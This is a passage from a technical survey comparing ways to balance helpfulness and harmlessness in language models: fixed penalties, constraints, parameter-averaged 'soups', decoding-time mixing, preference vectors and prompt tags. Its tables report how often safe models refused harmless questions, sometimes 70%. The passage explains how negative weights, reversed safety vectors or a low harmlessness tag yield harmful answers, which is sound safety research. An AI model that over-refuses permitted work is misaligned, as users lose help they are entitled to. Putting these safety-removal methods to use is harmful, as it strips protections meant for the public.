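The amount of harm a fixed weight allows also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose half of all requests are like the first prompt and half are like the one whose harmful answer scores 3. A safety weight of about 0.75 then gives 25% harm on average, nearly all of it on the second kind. If the second kind grows to nine requests in ten, average harm rises to about 44%. A model trained under a constraint would have the same problem, since its multiplier is fixed after training. But if the developer retrains on the new prompts with the same threshold, the multiplier rises until average harm meets the threshold, whereas retraining with the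 same weight gives about 44% harm again.

The effect of a weight can also depend on the training algorithm. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) tested fixed penalties on an agent that was supposed to avoid lava. When the algorithm added the rewards before computing the advantage, a lava weight of 0.01 had nearly the same effect as a weight of 1. With a second penalty active, this method still kept lava visits near the minimum, but computing a separate advantage for each objective and then adding the advantages allowed more visits at lava weights up to 0.5.

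### Compromises that no weights select

Strong duality assumes that the developer can choose any policy, including any mix of two others. A real choice may be narrower. Suppose only three policies are available, with these average scores:

| Policy | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

A, B and C are all on the Pareto front. If the safety threshold is 0.4, A fails, B and C pass, and B is the more helpful of the two. But no weights select B, because its weighted score is always 0.45, while A scores 1 − w and C scores w, and one of those is always at least 0.5. A point on the front is *supported* if it is optimal for some choice of weights, as A and C are, and *unsupported* otherwise, as B is.

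Slater's condition holds here, because C exceeds the threshold by 0.6. The best policy that meets the constraint has a helpfulness of 0.45, but the lowest upper bound from the Lagrangian is 0.6, at λ = 1. This difference is called a duality gap. No choice of multiplier can close it, because it arises from the absence of mixes in the set of available policies.

*A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) gives a larger example, in which a spaceship making a delivery must succeed at least 88% of the time and otherwise be as fast as possible. Each of the trip's two legs offers a direct route, a slow safe route and a risky teleporter, which makes nine policies. The fastest policy that meets the requirement goes out directly and returns by the safe route. It succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units of time on average,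 but it is unsupported, so training on a weighted sum can't find it.

A measured front can miss points that are supported. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained single networks to follow different weights on simulated control tasks. In their analysis, combining the objectives early canceled 60–65% of the training signal. They combined the objectives later in each update and also rewarded the network for behaving differently at different weights. This produced broader fronts than earlier methods while still using linear weights, so the earlier training had missed some supported compromises.

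### Choosing between policies at random

If the developer may pick a policy at random for each conversation, a mix of A and C can beat B on both objectives. Choosing A or C with equal probability gives an average score of 0.5 on each. Choosing A 60% of the time gives a helpfulness of 0.6 and a safety of 0.4, which exactly meets the threshold and closes the duality gap. The spaceship can also randomize. If it teleports out and returns by the safe route 65% of the time, and otherwise takes the safe route both ways, it succeeds in 90.25% of trips and takes 13.2 units of time on average.

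This works in general. Luo and Pappas prove that when policies may randomize, the front consists of flat pieces. Every corner is optimal for some weights, and every point between corners is a mix of them. Randomizing therefore removes unsupported points, but setting a weight still doesn't determine the mix. At a weight of 0.5, A, C and every mix of them tie, so the developer has to set the 60% directly.

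A random mix may also be unacceptable. With the 60% mix, six conversations in ten go to a policy with an average safety score of 0, so the constraint holds only on average. If every response had to score at least 0.4, the mix would fail, while B could pass if all its responses scored close to 0.45. Roijers and colleagues note that tossing a coin may be inappropriate in medical treatment, for example. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, adds that randomizing leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, which is hard to explain to practitioners.

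Putting the mix into one neural network can also be difficult. Language models choose their answers at random, so some set of probabilities would reproduce the 60% mix exactly. But training has to find parameters that produce those probabilities, and averaging the parameters of two networks does not generally average their behavior. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe finding a single set of parameters for an average policy as a difficult problem in itself. Moskovitz and colleagues call parameter averaging ineffective for deep networks, though they studied control tasks, not language models. With only two policies, a company can keep both models and pick one at random for each conversation, but it then has to store and run both. If it uses only one network, there may be compromises like B that are available but unsupported, even with a KL penalty.

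### Nonlinear scalarization

Another way to reach B is to combine the scores with the Tchebycheff function, which measures how far a policy falls short of an ideal point, here a score of 1 on both objectives. It multiplies the shortfall on each objective by that objective's weight and takes the larger result, plus a small term to break ties. The policy with the lowest value is selected. With equal weights, the larger weighted shortfall is 0.5 for A and C and 0.275 for B, so B is selected. Roijers and colleagues report that, with suitable weights, this function can select every policy on the Pareto front, supported or not.

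But the Tchebycheff function contains no threshold. If the safety weight drops below about 0.35, the function selects A, whose safety score is 0. A user who can set the weights can still choose an unsafe policy, as with a linear sum.

With a nonlinear function, unlike a linear one, it also matters whether the function is applied to each answer or to average scores. Suppose every answer from B scores 0.45 on both objectives, while A's answers all score 1 and 0 and C's all score 0 and 1. Applying the function to each answer ranks B above an even mix of A and C, because every answer in the mix has a shortfall of 0.5. Applying it to averages ranks the mix above B, because the mix's shortfall is then 0.25. Standard training rewards each answer separately, so it is naturally suited to applying the function to each answer, but a constraint on the average requires applying it to averages.

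A nonlinear function can enforce a threshold if the threshold is part of it. Vamplew and colleagues give every policy with a success rate of 88% or less a value of minus infinity and rank the others by speed, which is the constraint written as a score. They also show that applying such a rule one step at a time can select a slower policy than necessary. Halfway through the trip, the direct route home has a 90% chance of success, so the agent accepts it. It then has to take the slow route out to keep the whole trip above 88%. The resulting policy succeeds 90% of the time, the same as the best policy, but takes 19.9 units of time instead of 14.5.

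### The case for constraints over penalties

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that developers should stop using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements anywhere in deep learning. They use "fixed penalty" to mean a constant coefficient on the quantity that the requirement limits, and a safety weight is such a coefficient.

The first argument against treating a fixed weight as a constraint is that, outside convex problems, there may be no weight that gives the constrained solution. This argument is weaker for language models with a KL penalty, because the problem is concave in the policy's probabilities. It still applies when optimizing the parameters of a network that can't represent every policy.

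Ramirez and colleagues' second argument is that finding a working coefficient can take many trials. In a small classification task, the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the probability between about 50% and 54%, and the other six raised it to 75% or more. They also trained models with a multiplier that adjusts during training, using the same 20 values as step sizes. Fifteen of these runs reached 70%, with an accuracy of 84%, compared with 74% for the closest penalized model. They concede that a finer search might well find a working coefficient, so the experiment shows only that the search is laborious. For a language model, each trial could mean a full training run.

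The third argument is about accountability, and it carries over best to adjustable models. Others can check whether a model meets a threshold, and lowering the threshold visibly relaxes the requirement. Lowering a coefficient also relaxes the requirement, but it can look like routine tuning. Users of an adjustable model are meant to change the weights, so a user may lower the safety standard without anyone having decided to allow it.

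Ramirez and colleagues also discuss objections to their position. Penalties suit soft preferences that have no natural threshold, and they are often good enough in practice. Constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and on one of their examples the simplest version fails to converge without extra damping. A model that meets a constraint on its training data may still violate it on new data. They reply that penalties have this last problem too. That is true, but it gives no assurance that a constrained model will be safe in use.

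Their criticism does not extend to penalties that apply only when a policy violates the constraint. Suppose the penalty is a fixed amount for each unit of safety below 0.4 and zero otherwise. If that amount is above 1.375, B beats both A and C, although no linear weights could select it. The augmented Lagrangian, a related method, combines a multiplier with an extra penalty for violations. Hounie and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, it restores strong duality for a relaxed version of their fine-tuning problem even when the problem isn't convex.

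## Mixing separately trained models

Some adjustable models are mixes of experts, each trained on one objective, and the user sets the mixing coefficients. Nobody trains the intermediate mixes, so whether they meet a safety constraint depends on how the mixing works.

### Averaging the parameters

A network's parameters are the numbers that determine its behavior, and rewarded soups simply average them. The method of Rame and colleagues has three steps:

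1. Start from one instruction-following model and train N copies of it separately, each on a single reward. Call their parameters θ₁ to θ_N.
2. Try out many sets of coefficients λ₁ to λ_N, all non-negative and adding up to one. For each set, compute the averaged parameters λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Nθ_N, and keep the set that scores best on test prompts by the user's own standard.
3. Run the averaged model. It is a single network, so it costs no more to run than one expert.

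The user's preferences first matter in the second step, so changing them requires a new average but no training.

It is surprising that this works at all, because networks are not linear, and averaging two networks trained from scratch usually ruins both. The experts here share a starting point and stay fairly close to it. Earlier research had found that such networks are often *linearly mode connected*, meaning that performance holds up along the straight line from one set of parameters to the other. Rame and colleagues extend this idea to several rewards and state two working hypotheses. The first is that, for every reward Rₖ and all permitted coefficients,

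Rₖ(λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Nθ_N) ≥ λ₁Rₖ(θ₁) + … + λ_NRₖ(θ_N)

Here Rₖ(θ) is the average score of the model with parameters θ. If two experts score 4 and 8 on helpfulness, for example, their even mix should score at least 6. The second hypothesis is that the set of all soups,

{ λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Nθ_N : λᵢ ≥ 0, λ₁ + … + λ_N = 1 },

covers the Pareto front, so that every trade-off on the front is available from some soup. The front here means the best that the same training procedure could reach, since nobody knows the true one.

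Their main language experiments used LLaMA-7B, an early open model, to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. One reward measured how complete a summary was and the other how factual it was. They compared soups of two experts with a series of models, each retrained on a different weighted sum of the rewards. They measured hypervolume, here the area between a front and an ideal point, so lower is better. On news articles, the soups scored 0.367 and the retrained models 0.340. On Reddit posts, the soups did slightly better, scoring 1.176 against 1.186. The soups took only two training runs and nearly matched the whole series. They also scored above the straight line between the experts, as the first hypothesis requires.

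A mixed model sometimes scored higher than an expert on that expert's own reward. In an image generation experiment with two models of visual taste, the mix outscored the first expert in this way when the second expert had a coefficient of 0.1 or 0.2.

These were favorable conditions, though. Completeness and factuality conflict less than helpfulness and harmlessness do, and the rewards in the other language experiments all measured whether an answer was adequate, not whether it was harmless.

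### A minimum coefficient for safety

If the first hypothesis held for a safety score, a developer could use it to enforce a constraint. Let λ be the coefficient on the safety expert, and let S_safe and S_help be the average safety scores of the safety and helpfulness experts. The hypothesis then gives a lower bound on the safety of every mix:

S(λ) ≥ λ · S_safe + (1 − λ) · S_help

The developer can measure both experts before offering any mixes. If the safety expert is above the threshold τ and the helpfulness expert is below it, the bound reaches τ at

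λ_min = (τ − S_help) / (S_safe − S_help)

and every mix with at least this much of the safety expert meets the constraint.

Suppose 98% of the safety expert's answers are safe, 60% of the helpfulness expert's are, and the threshold is 90%. The safety expert's minimum coefficient is then 0.30/0.38, or about 0.79. If the developer adds a humor expert whose answers are safe only 40% of the time, the worst case is a mix of only the safety and humor experts. The minimum rises to 0.50/0.58, or about 0.86, which is enough however the rest is divided between helpfulness and humor. A fixed safety weight lacked this advantage because the weight needed depended on which soft objectives the user chose.

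But the hypothesis only describes what usually happens, and Rame and colleagues say that linear mode connectivity lacks full theoretical guarantees. They prove that their hypotheses hold approximately in a simplified case, where each reward is a quadratic function of the parameters. A quadratic reward with a peak curves downward everywhere, so its graph lies above the straight line between any two points on it, but a safety score may not have that shape.

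The dangerous requests from earlier show what can go wrong. Suppose the two experts differ only in their last layer, which computes a raw score for each token, and each answer is a single token. Averaging the parameters then averages the log-odds. Let β be 0.1, and let the harmful answer score 10 on helpfulness. A perfectly trained helpfulness expert has log-odds of harm of 100, and a perfectly trained safety expert has −10. With a coefficient of 0.9 on the safety expert, the soup's log-odds are

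0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 10 = 1

so it gives the harmful answer 73% of the time. By the first hypothesis, the figure should be no more than about 10%. The bound fails because the helpfulness expert favors harm much more strongly than the safety expert favors refusing, and a bound computed from how often each expert is safe ignores this difference in strength.

On a prompt whose harmful answer scores only 1, the same soup gives that answer about 0.03% of the time, far better than the bound. So the hypothesis could hold on average over a large set of prompts and still fail badly on the requests where harmful help is most valuable to the person asking. A minimum coefficient based on averages would not detect this.

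Even if the hypothesis is true, we learn little from it about safety at the low end of the range. At λ = 0, the bound is just the safety score of the helpfulness expert, which had no safety training after the shared starting point. If the starting model was already cautious, some of that caution may survive, but the method does nothing to preserve it. Rame and colleagues endorse "personalization within bounds" and suggest that experts trained on carefully inspected rewards could set those bounds. For this to work as a harmlessness constraint, every expert, including the one for helpfulness, would have to be acceptably harmless on its own.

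### When no average is optimal

The second hypothesis can fail too. Shi and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that, with a KL penalty, the best policy for some preference weights can be missing from the soups. Their proof uses a case small enough to check by hand.

There are three possible answers and three rewards, and each reward is 1 for a different answer and 0 for the other two. The reference model assigns equal probability to all three answers, and β is 1. A small two-layer network computes a score for each answer, and a softmax converts the scores to probabilities. Each expert gives its rewarded answer a score of 1 and the other two a score of 0.

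In this network, an answer's raw score is a number in the first layer times a number in the second. Averaging the parameters scales down both numbers, so the soup's raw scores are the squares of the coefficients: λ₁², λ₂² and λ₃². Now take preference weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The best policy needs raw scores of t, t + 1/3 and t + 2/3 for some t, since adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. The squares can't be negative, so t is at least zero, and the coefficients would have to add up to at least

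√(1/3) + √(2/3) ≈ 1.39

But they must add up to one, so no soup is the best policy.

In this example, the soup falls only slightly short of the best policy, which gives the third answer 44.8% of the time. A soup whose coefficients equal the preference weights gives it 42.4% of the time. The theorem proves that such cases exist, so an optimal soup isn't guaranteed for every weighting, but it doesn't establish how common or serious these cases are in large models. Shi and colleagues add that even when an optimal soup exists, finding its coefficients can be complicated, so using the preference weights as coefficients may give a worse model than necessary.

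They also point out that models with different parameters can behave identically. For example, reversing the signs of two particular matrices in an attention layer, a standard component of language models, leaves the model's behavior unchanged. But averaging that model with an unreversed copy can produce a model that performs worse than either. Experts trained briefly from the same start are unlikely to differ in this way, which is one reason the shared start matters.

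### Mixing probabilities instead

Rame and colleagues had already found, in image captioning, that combining two experts' predictions worked better than averaging their parameters, at twice the running cost. Multi-objective decoding, the method of Shi and colleagues, applies a similar idea to language models. At each step, every expert assigns a probability to each possible next token. The method raises each expert's probability to the power of that expert's preference weight, multiplies the results, and picks the token with the highest product:

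next token = the token s that maximizes π₁(s)^w₁ × π₂(s)^w₂ × … × π_N(s)^w_N

Here πᵢ(s) is the probability that expert i gives to token s after the text so far. The experts must share a token vocabulary, but they can have different sizes and architectures. The drawback is that every expert has to run for every token.

This rule gives the best policy for the weighted sum when applied to whole answers from optimal experts, whereas averaging the experts' parameters generally doesn't. In tests on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters and experts for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, mixing the experts during decoding gave better Pareto fronts than averaging their parameters for every pair of objectives. With equal weights on all three objectives, it also gave a 12.8% higher overall reward. Retraining still did better for harmlessness and humor.

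A method that approximates the weighted optimum more closely also reproduces its harmful behavior when the weights are unsafe. On the first dangerous request, where the harmful answer scores 1 on helpfulness, the log-odds of the harmful answer are 10 for the helpfulness expert and −10 for the safety expert. At a safety weight of 0.2, mixing gives 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. Sampling from the mixture would therefore produce the harmful answer 99.75% of the time, the same rate as a model trained at that weight.

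Picking the top token instead of sampling makes the change abrupt. If the harmful answer scores H on helpfulness and the reference model gives it the same probability as a refusal, the harmful answer is chosen whenever H exceeds w/(1 − w), where w is the safety weight. At a weight of 0.8, the model always refuses if H is below 4 and always complies if H is above 4.

Real experts are also imperfect, and Shi and colleagues bound the resulting loss. If each expert's log-probability for every answer is within L of the ideal expert's, the mixture falls short of the optimum by at most 2e^C · L, where C limits how far the experts are from the reference model. This bound is small when the experts are nearly optimal and have stayed close to the reference model. But L covers every possible answer, so one badly misjudged answer makes the bound weak. The bound also applies only to the weighted objective,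 not to safety. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that choosing one token at a time only approximates choosing among whole answers.

### Weights outside the intended range

The weights in the decoding formula can be negative. Shi and colleagues tested this with two experts trained from Alpaca-7B, one using people's judgments of which answers were better and the other using their judgments of which were safer. They kept the sum of the weights at one but let the safety expert's weight go below zero.

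| Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Harmlessness score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −8.26 | 7.28 |
| (2, −1) | −11.96 | 7.45 |
| (3, −2) | −13.47 | 8.59 |
| (4, −3) | −13.78 | 8.68 |
| (5, −4) | −14.88 | 7.49 |

The setting (1, 0) is within the intended range, and it already scores −8.26. The harm scores come from a model in the Safe RLHF family, which places the boundary between safe and unsafe answers at zero, so the average answer at this setting is on the unsafe side. A negative weight on harmlessness rewards harm directly. At (5, −4), the combined objective is five times helpfulness minus four times harmlessness, and the score falls to −14.88. When asked for help with a violent crime at this setting, the mixture gave an enthusiastic and harmful reply. Helpfulness peaked at (4, −3), so moving from there to (5, −4) made the answers worse on both objectives.

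Soups did not work here. With weights of (5, −4), the averaged network repeated a single word, probably because its parameters were far from any that training had produced. Mixing at decoding time avoids this by combining the outputs of two working networks.

Shi and colleagues conclude that a model trained to avoid harm has also learned what harm looks like, so an attacker doesn't need to train an unsafe model. A safety expert therefore protects only while outsiders can't choose its weight. A company that runs the models itself can reject negative weights with a simple check. If it publishes the experts, anyone can mix them with any weights.

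Other methods include negative values by design. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, train two experts for each objective, one on people's choices and the other on the same choices reversed. Subtracting the second expert's parameters from the first's gives a *preference vector*, a direction in which the objective improves. The user then sets how far to move along each one:

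θ = θ_base + η_help · φ_help + η_harmless · φ_harmless

Here θ_base is the starting model, φ_help and φ_harmless are the preference vectors, and η_help and η_harmless are their coefficients. Both coefficients default to 1, and Liang and colleagues tested values from −1 to 1.

Unlike preference weights, the coefficients don't have to add up to one, so a user who wants more helpfulness can raise η_help without lowering η_harmless. But the harmlessness score can still fall when the user adds other vectors. On LLaMA-3.2 with 3 billion parameters, the starting model scored −2.27 on harmlessness, and adding both vectors raised this to 3.59. Adding further vectors for honesty and emotionally supportive answers lowered it to 2.67, although the harmlessness coefficient was the same. The model was still much safer than at the start, but setting a minimum value for η_harmless would not by itself have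 prevented the drop.

Setting η_harmless to zero removes the safety vector, and a negative value reverses it. Liang and colleagues found that negative coefficients have the opposite effect, which they consider useful for neutral qualities such as length. Reversing harmlessness has no obvious legitimate use outside research. The method also requires training a model to prefer harmful answers, which the developer then has to keep secure.

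The reversed expert improves the result. On LLaMA-3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the full method had a harmlessness score of 3.25, compared with 1.27 for vectors made only from the ordinary experts. The measured directions of the reversed and ordinary experts were roughly opposite but far from exactly so, which means that subtracting the reversed expert changes the direction of the step as well as its length.

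### Moving the ends of the range

The ends of the range are the least safe part of a soup, so one could use different experts there. Bone Soups, a 2025 method that Lee and colleagues describe, trains each expert on a skewed combination of all the rewards instead of on one reward. One expert might train on 80% helpfulness and 20% harmlessness, and the other on the reverse. The method accounts for this skew when it converts the user's preference weights into mixing coefficients.

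If the coefficients stayed between zero and one, this would build in a minimum safety weight, because no mix would correspond to less than 20% harmlessness. But the purpose of the conversion is to reach trade-offs beyond the experts themselves. To match a request for 100% helpfulness with these two experts, one would need coefficients of 4/3 and −1/3, since

4/3 × (80%, 20%) − 1/3 × (20%, 80%) = (100%, 0%)

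The second expert, which is the more harmless model, has a negative coefficient, so the mix subtracts it. A developer who wanted the built-in minimum would have to give up the extra range that negative coefficients allow. The minimum would also need to be high enough, and a safety weight of 0.2 was far too low for the dangerous requests above.

An aligned model can also be mixed with one that has had no alignment training. To reduce overconfidence, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, mixed instruction-tuned models with the base models they came from. Calibration error measures the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. On a test of general knowledge and reasoning, instruction tuning raised the calibration error of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3 from 0.02 to 0.53. Mixing reversed much of this increase. For the larger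 models, a roughly even mix often worked best, and it could be more accurate than either parent.

This gives developers a practical reason to choose a setting that weakens safety training. Hu and colleagues found that toxic output increased as the mixes moved closer to the base model, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed about the same. No mix was less safe than the base model, which provides a lower bound of sorts. But the base model lacks full safety training, and this bound is weaker than the straight line in the first soup hypothesis. Hu and colleagues advise thorough safety testing of any mix chosen for its accuracy.

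### Mixes that are safe

None of this means that mixed models are usually unsafe. Liang and colleagues also built a soup from a helpfulness expert and a harmlessness expert and compared it with Safe RLHF, which trains under an explicit constraint. They had GPT-4o rate the answers, and they measured how often each model refused harmless factual questions. These are the results for LLaMA-3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

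| Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soup | 8.604 | 5.810 | 18.9% |
| Safe RLHF | 8.436 | 5.936 | 21.2% |
| Preference vectors | 8.043 | 6.092 | 10.1% |
| Training that puts safe answers first | 6.530 | 5.598 | 6.7% |

The soup was as harmless as the model trained under a constraint. GPT-4o also rated the soup higher on the two other base models in the study, and human judges ranked the two methods close together, with the soup slightly ahead. An automatic toxicity detector gave a different order on the 8-billion-parameter model, scoring the preference vectors as less toxic than both the soup and the constrained model. Still, the results are good evidence that a simple average can be safe at a well-chosen setting, without any constraint in training.

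The method in the last row of the table learned from pairs of answers, preferring the more helpful answer only when both were safe and otherwise the more harmless one. This is closer to a non-negotiable objective than a soup is, yet the resulting model was much less harmless than the soup. Giving safety priority in the training data evidently doesn't ensure a safe model.

The two safest methods also refused about one harmless question in five. When Liang and colleagues made preference vectors with reinforcement learning instead of their usual, simpler training, the same model's harmlessness score rose from 3.25 to 5.93, but its refusals of harmless questions rose from 10% to 70%. Much of the apparent safety gain may be a greater tendency to refuse, so developers should measure both harmlessness and refusals of harmless questions.

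Shi and colleagues also found safe settings. They mixed the probabilities of a coding model, a safety-tuned model and a general assistant. The coding model alone scored 5 on a toxicity test, where lower is better. With a weight of 0.75 on the coding model and just 0.1 on the safety-tuned model, the mixture scored 0.58, whereas the weighted average of the three models' scores would have been about 3.9. The mixture was also better at coding than the coding model alone. Toxic remarks may be easier to suppress than help with dangerous requests, but the safety-tuned model doesn't always need a large weight.

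These results establish that particular mixes are safe, but they do not cover the other mixes a user could reach by changing the coefficients. Even if a soup passes at one ratio, a user could still shift all the weight to the helpfulness expert.

### Predicting the safety of a mix

With many experts, a developer can't test every mix. *SLIM* (Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo, 2026) proposes testing only the individual experts and the even mix of each pair, which takes 8 + 28 = 36 tests for eight experts. It then fits the one quadratic surface that passes through all 36 results, and uses that surface to predict the scores of every other mix whose coefficients are non-negative and add up to one.

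They tried this on Gemma-2 with 9 billion parameters and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. Each model had two experts for following instructions, two for mathematics, two for coding, one for translation and one for safety. The safety score was the percentage of harmful requests that a model refused. They used HarmBench, a set of 320 harmful requests, to help select the coefficients, and held back WildGuardTest, which has 749, for the final test. They compared their method with others, including evolutionary merging, which repeatedly tests mixes and adjusts the best ones. Its coefficients need not add up to one.

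| Model | Gemma, HarmBench | Gemma, WildGuardTest | Llama, HarmBench | Llama, WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety expert | 75.6 | 62.5 | 54.7 | 46.1 |
| Official instruction-tuned model | 72.5 | 65.7 | 71.6 | 78.9 |
| One of the mathematics experts | 3.4 | 10.0 | 9.7 | 10.9 |
| Average of the eight experts' scores | 28.7 | 28.8 | 23.4 | 24.0 |
| Even mix of the eight experts | 43.8 | 38.3 | 21.9 | 25.5 |
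| Mix chosen by SLIM | 84.4 | 58.5 | 81.2 | 75.2 |
| Evolutionary merging | 94.3 | 57.0 | 90.8 | 52.7 |

The first soup hypothesis holds for safety if the even mix scores at least as high as the average of the eight experts' scores. In the table, the mix did so in three of the four columns. On HarmBench, Llama's mix fell short by about 1.5 points, or five requests, which could be chance. The hypothesis therefore looks like a reasonable rule of thumb for refusals, but a mix can satisfy it and still be unsafe. The even mix refused fewer than half of the harmful requests in every column, because most of its experts refused very few.

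The mixes that SLIM chose did much better. On HarmBench, both refused more often than any of their component experts. But SLIM selects mixes by their average score across five skills, so it would choose a less safe mix if the gain in mathematics or coding were large enough. A developer who needs to enforce a constraint would have to add it to the search.

That developer would also need to be careful about relying on the predictions. The fitted surface predicted a refusal rate of 96% for the mix it selected on Gemma, but the measured rate was 84%. With a threshold of 90%, a developer relying on the prediction would have accepted a mix that fell short. Across 150 other mixes, the average error for safety was 9.2 points on Gemma and 4.4 on Llama, although the surface ranked the mixes by safety quite accurately. Jeong and colleagues also note that searching for the highest prediction tends to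 select mixes whose predicted scores are too high. The surface is therefore useful for finding candidates, but they still need to be tested.

The choice of test also affects which mix looks safer. On Llama, evolutionary merging refused 90.8% of requests on HarmBench, which was used in selecting its coefficients, but only 52.7% of the held-out harmful requests. SLIM's mix refused 81.2% on HarmBench and 75.2% of the held-out requests. A developer who compared only the HarmBench results would have chosen the evolutionary merge, which complied with almost half of the held-out requests.

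## Controllable preference optimization: target scores in the prompt

Mixing experts requires a separately trained model for each objective. *Controllable Preference Optimization* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by training one model and letting the user write the desired scores for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness into the prompt as tags. Each tag (a "preference token") names an objective and gives it a score from 1 to 5, and a prompt can include tags for one or more objectives.

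A low target score for harmlessness is a request for a less harmless answer, whereas a low preference weight on harmlessness means that it counts for little.

### Two training stages

The first stage is ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, with each answer's scores written into its prompt. The model learns to reproduce a good answer after high scores and a bad answer after low ones. Guo and colleagues used 114,000 examples, of which about half were ordinary conversations and the rest had tags for one, two or three objectives in equal proportions.

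If this stage worked perfectly, the model would follow Bayes' rule:

π(y|x, c) = p(y|x) · p(c|x, y) / p(c|x)

Here c is the requested score, p(y|x) is how often answer y follows prompt x in the training data, and p(c|x, y) is the probability that y has score c. If each answer has one fixed score, p(c|x, y) is either one or zero, and the rule filters out every answer that doesn't have the requested score. A perfect model would then never give an answer labeled harmful when the user requests the highest harmlessness score. No preference weight can achieve this. The same model would give only harmful answers when the user requests the lowest score.

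The second stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Each instruction comes with four answers from different models, and each answer gets a total score

R = ω₁g₁ + ω₂g₂ + ω₃g₃

- gᵢ = −λᵢ · |pᵢ − cᵢ| if the prompt has a tag for objective i
- gᵢ = pᵢ if it does not

where pᵢ is the answer's score on objective i and cᵢ is the requested score. An objective with a tag should land on its target, and an objective without one should be as high as possible. Guo and colleagues set every ω to 1/3 and every λ to 0.5. In each pair, the answer with the higher R is the winner y₊ and the other is the loser y₋. Training then lowers

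−log σ( β · log[ π(y₊|c, x) / π₀(y₊|c, x) ] − β · log[ π(y₋|c, x) / π₀(y₋|c, x) ] )

This makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely, relative to the reference model. Changing the tag can reverse which of the same two answers is the winner.

### Safer than requested counts as an error

If the user requests a harmlessness score of 5, the maximum, the term −|p − 5| equals p − 5, which rises with the answer's harmlessness. If the user requests a 1, the minimum, the term becomes 1 − p, so each extra point of harmlessness lowers the total. Requesting a 1 therefore acts like a negative weight on harmlessness, similar to the negative weights that Shi and colleagues tried when mixing experts.

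Two answers to a dangerous request might score the same on helpfulness and honesty, while the harmful answer scores 1 on harmlessness and the refusal scores 5. If harmlessness had a weight of zero, training would leave their odds unchanged. If the prompt instead asks for a harmlessness score of 1, the harmful answer matches the target. The refusal misses it by four points and loses 1/3 × 0.5 × 4 ≈ 0.67 in reward, so training makes it less likely.

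A request of 5 is not a constraint either, because it gives each point of harmlessness a weight of 1/6, while each point of untagged helpfulness has a weight of 1/3. If all scores are on the same scale, a harmful answer is still preferred to the refusal when it is more than two points more helpful.

Guo and colleagues also trained models on one objective at a time, which isolates the effect of the distance term. These are the harmlessness scores, where higher is safer:

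| Training | Lowest request | Highest request |
|---|---|---|
| Tags in fine-tuning only | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| Tags, then ordinary DPO | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Tags, then DPO with the distance term | 1.56 | 7.64 |

A model fine-tuned without tags scored 2.6. The first stage alone gave weak control, far from the perfect filter. Ordinary DPO made the model safer but removed the control, since the highest and lowest requests then gave nearly the same result. Adding the distance term restored the control, mostly by cutting the score at the lowest request, which fell by about 6 compared with ordinary DPO, while the score at the highest request rose by about 0.4. This is a success by the method's own standard, because the model follows the tag.

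### One tag at a time

The main experiments started from Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The helpfulness and honesty scores came from UltraFeedback, an existing dataset that lacks safety data, so Guo and colleagues built UltraSafety, which contains 3,000 harmful instructions. Each instruction comes with a jailbreak prompt, which is text meant to get around a model's safety training, and four answers from a pool of 16 models. GPT-4 labeled each answer harmful or harmless, so harmlessness has only two levels in this data, represented in the prompt by target scores of 1 and 5.

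The harmlessness test used 200 jailbreak prompts from a public prompt-hacking competition, sorted into three levels of difficulty. According to the paper, GPT-4 graded every objective from 1 to 10, but the printed instructions for harmlessness allow only a 0 or a 1, and one reported average is 0.27. Most of the harmlessness scores match ten times the share of answers judged harmless, so a score of 7.30 probably means that about 73% of answers were judged harmless.

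| Model | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without tags | 6.53 | 8.20 | 2.58 | 5.77 |
| PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm | 6.65 | 8.14 | 2.96 | 5.92 |
| DPO | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 | 6.38 |
| Curry-DPO, which trains on the objectives in turn | 6.90 | 8.22 | 5.02 | 6.71 |
| Controllable, helpfulness tag at 5 | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
| Controllable, honesty tag at 5 | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
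| Controllable, harmlessness tag at 5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |
| Controllable, best tag for each test | 7.11 | 8.66 | 7.30 | 7.69 |

The headline result, in the last row, combines the helpfulness score from the model with the helpfulness tag, the honesty score with the honesty tag, and the harmlessness score with the harmlessness tag. No single setting averages more than 6.71, which is also Curry-DPO's average. LLaMA-2-Chat, an open model of the same size trained on different data, averaged 6.92 without any tags.

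With the right tag, though, the method beats every baseline trained on the same data on all three tests. Harmlessness shows a large gain, from 5.14 for DPO to 7.30, and human graders gave a similar score of 7.12. A company that can identify the type of each request could attach the matching tag to the prompt and get close to the headline result. Guo and colleagues argue that not every objective needs to be maximized all the time, and that maximizing fewer objectives creates fewer conflicts. Their results support this as long as someone reliably chooses the right tag.

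Choosing harmlessness for every prompt cuts helpfulness from 7.11 to 4.09 and honesty from 8.66 to 6.37. It also doesn't guarantee safety, since the score on the hardest jailbreak prompts was only 5.50.

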